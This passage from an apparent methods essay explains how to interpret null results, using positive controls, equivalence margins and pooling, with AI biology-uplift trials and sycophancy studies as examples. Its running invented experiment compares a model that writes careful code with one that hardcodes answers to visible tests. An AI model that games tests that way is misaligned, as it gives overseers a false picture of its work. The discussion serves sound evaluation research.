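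Reading the transcripts exposed both errors, and the experimenters recommend reading ten before relying on any detector. Ten is plenty for errors this common, but an error that affects 5% of runs has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten random transcripts. The improved classifier was checked on only 35 transcripts that weren't used to design it, and it matched one person's labels on all of them. Zero errors in 35 is compatible with an error rate of up to 8%. Only 9 of the 35 contained an open response, so the classifier could miss up to 28% of open responses. An error rate of that size would not explain a gap of 88 points.

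### Positive controls and assay sensitivity

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from one that works less well or not at all. When a new drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. The second explanation is a serious possibility in depression and anxiety, where trials often fail to distinguish even established drugs from placebo.

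The recommended remedy is a trial with three arms: the new drug, a placebo and, as a positive control, a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the trial could detect an effective drug, so the null result is informative. If neither beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug. The FDA applies the same reasoning to safety. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it.

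A coding experiment could add an arm in which the model is told to hardcode answers to the visible tests. If the hidden tests cannot separate that arm from the careful version, a null result for the test-focused version is uninformative. The extra arm can also measure the tests' sensitivity. If reviewers confirm that all 100 of its solutions fail to generalize and the hidden tests reject 40, the estimated sensitivity is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 50%. Ma and colleagues used a similar check on their formal specifications, which state what a program must do. They required each specification to reject the original faulty code, and they tested whether it also rejected slightly altered versions of the correct code.

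A positive control should resemble the effect the experimenter is looking for. Tests that catch blatant hardcoding may still miss subtler failures. In a benchmark of AI-written tests described by Wu and colleagues, the best system's tests distinguished the original bug from the official fix on 59% of tasks. They did this and also classified every sampled patch correctly on only 9%. For the coding question, a better control might be a model trained to take shortcuts on just enough tasks to lower its true pass rate by about 15 points.

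The FDA also warns that a company hoping to show no difference has much less reason to run a careful trial than one hoping to show a difference, because patients who skip their pills and doctors who misclassify outcomes make a real effect harder to see. Noisy measurements do work against such a company, since they widen the confidence interval and make equivalence harder to show. But a developer who wants to report that a disposition is harmless benefits from a weak manipulation and from tests that miss bad code.

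### Excuses for a null result

Someone convinced that dispositions matter could use this list to dismiss every null result, by saying that the manipulation was too weak, the tests were too insensitive, or the tasks offered no temptation. A reader of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* raised a similar worry about the paper's idea that models have different personas in different contexts. The reader couldn't see what would falsify the idea, since its supporters could explain any later finding as another split between contexts.

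A reader can reasonably attribute a null result to an experiment that could not detect the effect, but by Bayes' theorem the result should still lower the reader's confidence that the effect exists. Suppose a reader gives even odds that the disposition has a 15-point effect, and even odds that the experiment could detect it. The experiment has 80% power if it can detect the effect, and otherwise finds a significant difference only 5% of the time, by chance. The probability of a null result is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 57.5% if the effect is real and 95% if it is not. After a null result, the reader's probability for the effect should fall from 50% to 38%. Assuming the effect is real, the reader should now be 83% sure that the experiment could not detect it. If a positive control then shows that the experiment could have detected the effect, the probability that the effect is real falls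 to 17%.

An excuse for a null result is much more convincing when the experimenter states it as a condition before collecting data. Some journals require this for registered reports, a format in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. The *Registered report guidelines* of the Discover journals ask for "outcome-neutral criteria", such as positive controls and the absence of floor or ceiling effects, that the data must meet for a fair test of the hypothesis. Taylor & Francis's *Registered report guidelines* have reviewers check after the study whether the data met the approved conditions.

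For the coding question, a plan could require that the manipulation change the model's behavior in at least 80% of runs on a separate test, that the careful version pass between 30% and 90% of tasks, and that the hidden tests reject at least 70% of the positive control's bad code. None of these conditions depends on whether the careful and test-focused versions differ. If the experiment meets all three and finds no difference, anyone who blames a weak manipulation or insensitive tests has to explain why the checks were inadequate. If it fails any of them, a null result doesn't count as evidence that the disposition is harmless.

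## How null results are reported, misread and combined

An experiment that meets every condition in its plan can still mislead readers if its write-up reports "no significant difference" as "no difference". Surveys of published papers show that this error is common.

### How common the misreading is

Freiman, Chalmers and colleagues published the best-known early survey in 1978, covering 71 randomized clinical trials with "negative" results. Of these, 67 had less than a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement of 25%, and 50 had less than a 90% chance of detecting one of 50%. They also computed a 90% confidence interval for each trial from its observed results. The interval included a 25% improvement in 57 trials and a 50% improvement in 34, so nearly half of the trials were compatible with a large benefit.

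A 2019 commentary in *Nature* by Amrhein, Greenland and McShane reported that about half of 791 articles in five journals had wrongly interpreted a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* quotes the commentary and describes a case from a dispute about whether a virus threatens wild Pacific salmon. A laboratory team proposed three ways in which fighting off a virus might reduce the fish's energy or harm their health, and rejected all three because the results were not significant.

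In *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology* (2018), Aczel, Palfi and colleagues read 412 abstracts from three psychology journals and found 137 statements that an effect was absent or not significant.

| Kind of statement | Typical wording | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, about people in general | "The intervention has no effect" | 32 |
| Wrong, about the sample only | "There was no difference between the groups" | 66 |
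| Correct | "The analysis did not show a significant effect" | 25 |
| Based on a Bayes factor | "The Bayes factor favored the null hypothesis" | 14 |

Aczel and colleagues add the first two rows to conclude that 72% of the statements were misinterpretations. Including the second row is more debatable, because an expert may read "there was no difference" as shorthand for "no significant difference", even though it is literally false of almost any sample (the invented dataset has a difference of 15 points). Counting only claims about people in general gives 23%. The shorthand still misleads readers without statistical training, who will take it literally.

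The conclusions were often better than the reasoning behind them. When Aczel and colleagues computed Bayes factors for 63 of the tests with a default prior, all of them favored no effect, but only two, both from studies with more than 300 participants, did so by more than 10 to 1. The share that favored no effect by more than 3 to 1 was 75% with that prior but 25% with another reasonable one. The large medical trials that Hoekstra and colleagues reanalyzed gave stronger support for no effect on average, so the misreading is probably most harmful in fields that run small studies.

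### When a null result "replicates"

Repeating a small study that found no effect does little to show that no effect exists if the second study is also small. Pawel and colleagues examined 15 null results from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated published laboratory experiments. One of the project's criteria counted a replication as a success if neither the original nor the repeat was significant. A team can nearly always meet that criterion by collecting very little data. Pawel and colleagues compared it with two criteria that require both studies to provide evidence that the effect is absent.

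| Criterion, applied to both studies | Pairs that pass, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No significant effect | 11 |
| Equivalent to zero within 0.74 standard deviations | 4 |
| Data favor no effect by more than 3 to 1 | 1 |

The other 11 pairs were inconclusive under the equivalence test, even with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that three of the four effects that passed came from one pair of very large studies, with samples of 514 and 1,153. Each of those three effects was significant in at least one of the two studies, so none had counted as a success under the first criterion. At most one of the 11 effects that had counted as successes therefore passed the equivalence test.

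One pair of original and replication studies counted as a successful replication of a null result even though both studies had samples of three, their estimates lay outside the equivalence margin, and the Bayes factors slightly favored an effect. Another pair had larger studies and smaller estimates, and its Bayes factors favored no effect by 5 to 1 and 4.1 to 1. That pair narrowly failed the equivalence test because the original study's p-value was 0.06.

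Reviewers objected that Pawel and colleagues had chosen the margin after seeing the data. They responded by repeating the analysis with other margins. Fewer than half the pairs pass at every margin up to one standard deviation, and 11 pairs pass only if the margin is more than two standard deviations. Another reviewer found the criticism a little uncharitable, since the cancer project had used five criteria, and doubted that the mistake was common. Pawel and colleagues had no systematic count, but had found the mistake in three large replication projects. The other two projects, in psychology and experimental philosophy, supplied only four pairs. Three were inconclusive under equivalence tests, though most of the Bayes factors gave some support for no effect.

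### Two trials of AI help with biology tasks

Several teams have run randomized trials to test whether an AI model helps people with biology tasks. Because the answer matters for security, journalists and policymakers have had to interpret null results from small samples.

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested GPT-4, a model now long out of date. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the model. Graders scored each answer out of 10 without knowing which arm it came from. With the model, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students.

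Neither difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups. If the correction covered all 50 combinations, it lowered the significance level from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per arm and one-sided tests, this stricter level raises the minimum detectable difference from about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested.

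According to Walsh (2024), critics objected mainly to this correction. They had a good case, because the obvious main question was whether the model makes answers more accurate, and a single main test needs no correction. But OpenAI would have had to name that test before seeing the data, since picking it afterward makes false positives more likely. OpenAI noted that standard corrections guard against false positives, while in a safety evaluation missing a real effect may be worse.

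OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" is a claim about the upper end of a confidence interval, but the report's text gives no interval. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points had only just reached one-sided significance, its 90% interval would have run from 0 to about 1.8 points. Judging whether 1.8 points is mild requires a threshold, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had worked one out.

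Readers interpreted the same results differently. Semafor, a news site, reported that GPT-4 made the task slightly easier. The title of an online post said that OpenAI's report also found "no effect of current LLMs" on the viability of such attacks, although the post's author cautioned that the sample was too small to detect small effects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that even a tiny effect could matter in this field, and that a null result for GPT-4 would not apply to GPT-5.

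Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial in a working laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One co-author explained the motive in an account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory skill. The team randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or with AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm each novice was in.

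Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was uninformative mainly because the tasks were too hard. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power to detect that difference. With the success rate actually seen in the internet arm, the power was only 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. (This differs from the circular "observed power" that Hoenig and Heisey criticized, because only the baseline comes from the data, not the effect.)

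With success rates this low, whether the trial excludes the planned effect depends on the scale. Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. But the planned rates imply a risk ratio of 2.15, which is inside the reported interval for that ratio. A reader can therefore rule out the planned effect only by assuming that AI models add a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate rather than multiplying it.

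Hong and colleagues conclude that AI models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, but were associated with a modest benefit. The first claim is too strong, because the interval includes a doubling, which most people would call substantial. They are more careful in their discussion, where they say that the low success rates limit how informative the result is.

The claim of a modest benefit comes from other outcomes. The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI arm succeeded, against 55% of the other arm (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session the p-value was 0.025, but leaving people out after randomization can make the arms less comparable. In a model fitted afterward to all five tasks, AI access multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).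 The AI arm also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because the same people attempted all the steps and nobody could reach a later step without completing the earlier ones.

Active Site's summary of its own trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports no significant advantage on the core tasks but a "positive trend". The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both at once, the narrowing may be due as much to the other forecasts as to the trial.

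In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a large effect on computer-based tasks. Access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Comparing this effect with the laboratory trial's requires a test of the difference between them. One significant result and one null result do not by themselves show that AI helps on a computer but not in a laboratory. The laboratory trial's main result is an odds ratio of 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3, which slightly overlaps the interval for computer-based tasks. A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the effects probably do differ, although the calculation is rough because the whole laboratory trial had only nine successes.

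### Two null results with careful wording

Some AI researchers describe their null results more cautiously. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them they were wrong. One model initially called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, which left little room for that rate to rise. To test whether this ceiling explained which models abandoned correct answers, Jittham correlated the share of reviews each model initially called genuine with how often it abandoned a correct answer. The correlation was −0.16 (p = 0.77, interval about −0.85 to +0.70).

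An appendix calls this result "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect", and adds that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 models. "Inconclusive" is correct, since the interval covers nearly every possible correlation. But another appendix to the same paper uses the same coefficient to claim that the starting rate does not straightforwardly predict which models give way. That claim treats an inconclusive result as a negative finding, a mistake researchers can make even after doing the power calculation.

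Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, tested whether rewriting an AI system's stored notes to remove ambiguity makes different models interpret them more consistently. On 172 notes, factual agreement among three models rose by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. They report a minimum detectable difference of about 0.033 and estimate that detecting a difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many notes. They suggest that the benefit may be real but small, or that the models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the notes' wording, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

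They also admit to checking the averages five times during data collection. The effect that looked most consistent in the early checks did not appear in the final results, which is a good reason to fix the sample size in advance.

If anything, Vadnere and Lonarkar claim too little. Their 90% interval would run from about −0.011 to +0.029. Anyone who had decided beforehand that a change of 0.03 was too small to matter could conclude from these data that the rewriting made no important difference to factual agreement. Vadnere and Lonarkar set no such margin, so their result is only a failure to detect an effect.

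### Why null results are not votes

The "also" in the title of the post about OpenAI's study refers to a report that the research organization RAND published a week earlier, which the post describes as finding no effect. Counting two null results in a row as two votes for "no effect" can be badly misleading. Of the 24 streptokinase trials, 19 had null results, even though the drug saves lives.

Suppose five teams run the invented experiment, and each gets 15 passes out of 20 for the careful version and 12 out of 20 for the test-focused one. Every team has a null result, so a vote count gives five votes for "no effect" and none against. But together the teams have 75 passes out of 100 against 60 out of 100, which is a significant difference (*z* = 2.26, with a p-value of about 0.02, or about 0.035 by Fisher's exact test). The 95% interval for the difference runs from +2 to +28 points.

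| Invented data | Passes | p-value (z-test) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five studies | 15 and 12 of 20 | 0.31 | −14 to +44 |
| All five together | 75 and 60 of 100 | 0.02 | +2 to +28 |

*Intervals use the simple normal formula.*

Likelihood ratios show how much information is lost by counting only whether each study was significant. If a reader knows only that each of the five studies was "not significant", each contributes a ratio of 1.16 in favor of no difference over a 15-point difference, and together they favor no difference by about 2 to 1. With the actual counts, each study instead contributes a ratio of 1.68 in favor of the 15-point difference, and together they favor it by about 13 to 1. That figure overstates the support for a difference, but even under the uniform priors that favored no difference after one study, the five studies together favor a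 difference by about 2 to 1.

A reviewer who counts votes, requiring a majority of significant results, becomes more likely to miss a real difference as low-powered studies accumulate. If the true difference is 15 points and each study has 18% power, the chance that most studies are significant is about 4% with five studies and about 1 in 8,000 with 25. Pooling the results instead gives 63% power with five studies and more than 99% with 25.

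Adding up the raw counts works here because every study has arms of equal size. The general method takes a weighted average of the observed differences, with

weight of a study = 1/(its standard error)²,

so that precise studies count for more. The standard error of the average is 1/√(sum of the weights). Five studies with a standard error of 14.6 points each give 14.6/√5, or about 6.5 points.

Pooling assumes that the studies estimate the same effect, or at least effects similar enough for an average to be useful. It also assumes that their errors are independent. If all five teams tested the same two fine-tuned models, they would share whatever accidents happened in training, and if all five used tasks in which the agent could look up the official fix, they would share that flaw too. The pooled interval would then be narrow and in the wrong place. (Five teams getting identical counts would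 itself be suspicious, since chance alone should scatter their differences by about 15 points.)

A pooled result can also be null, and this doesn't by itself show that no effect exists. One of the cancer project's criteria counted a replication as a success if the original and the repeat were not significant when combined, and ten of the 15 pairs met it. Pawel and colleagues object that this criterion has the same fault as the first one. They suggest testing the combined estimate for equivalence instead, though perhaps with a stricter threshold than two separate tests would need.

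### Null results that nobody publishes

Pooling also depends on finding all the studies. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 social-science studies from a program that had kept a record of every one, so they could trace the null results. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results. Most of the missing null results were never submitted to a journal, because researchers often did not write them up.

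Suppose 100 teams run the invented experiment and publish only significant results. If the true difference is 15 points, about 18 teams publish, and the average published gap is about 36 points. If the true difference is zero, about five teams publish, and the average gap, ignoring its direction, is about 35 points. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the size of the published effects about whether the true difference is 15 points or zero. The number of published studies would help only if readers knew how many teams had run the experiment. If all 100 teams published, the pooled estimate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the two cases easily.

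Selection also affects which null results readers notice. An exploratory analysis by Aczel and colleagues suggests that researchers are less likely to build an argument on a non-significant result when its p-value is low. If so, the null results that reach an abstract would look more convincing than the rest. Registered reports help with both problems.

### How to word a null result

Phrases such as "no difference", "comparable performance" and "at most a small effect" are claims about the true difference that a non-significant test cannot support. "No significant difference" is accurate but doesn't give readers an estimate to pool or show how large an effect the study could have missed. A better sentence gives the counts, the estimated difference, its interval and the smallest effect that the data rule out. For the laboratory trial, it could be: "Four of 77 novices with AI models and 5 of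 76 without completed the core tasks (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data rule out an increase only if it is to more than about 2.6 times the completion rate without models."

If the experimenter set an equivalence margin in advance, the next sentence should state it and say whether the 90% interval lies inside it. For the invented coding experiment, which had no margin, one sentence is enough:

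> The careful version passed 15 of 20 tasks and the test-focused version passed 12 of 20, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −13 to +40). These data rule out an advantage for the careful version only if it is larger than about 40 points.
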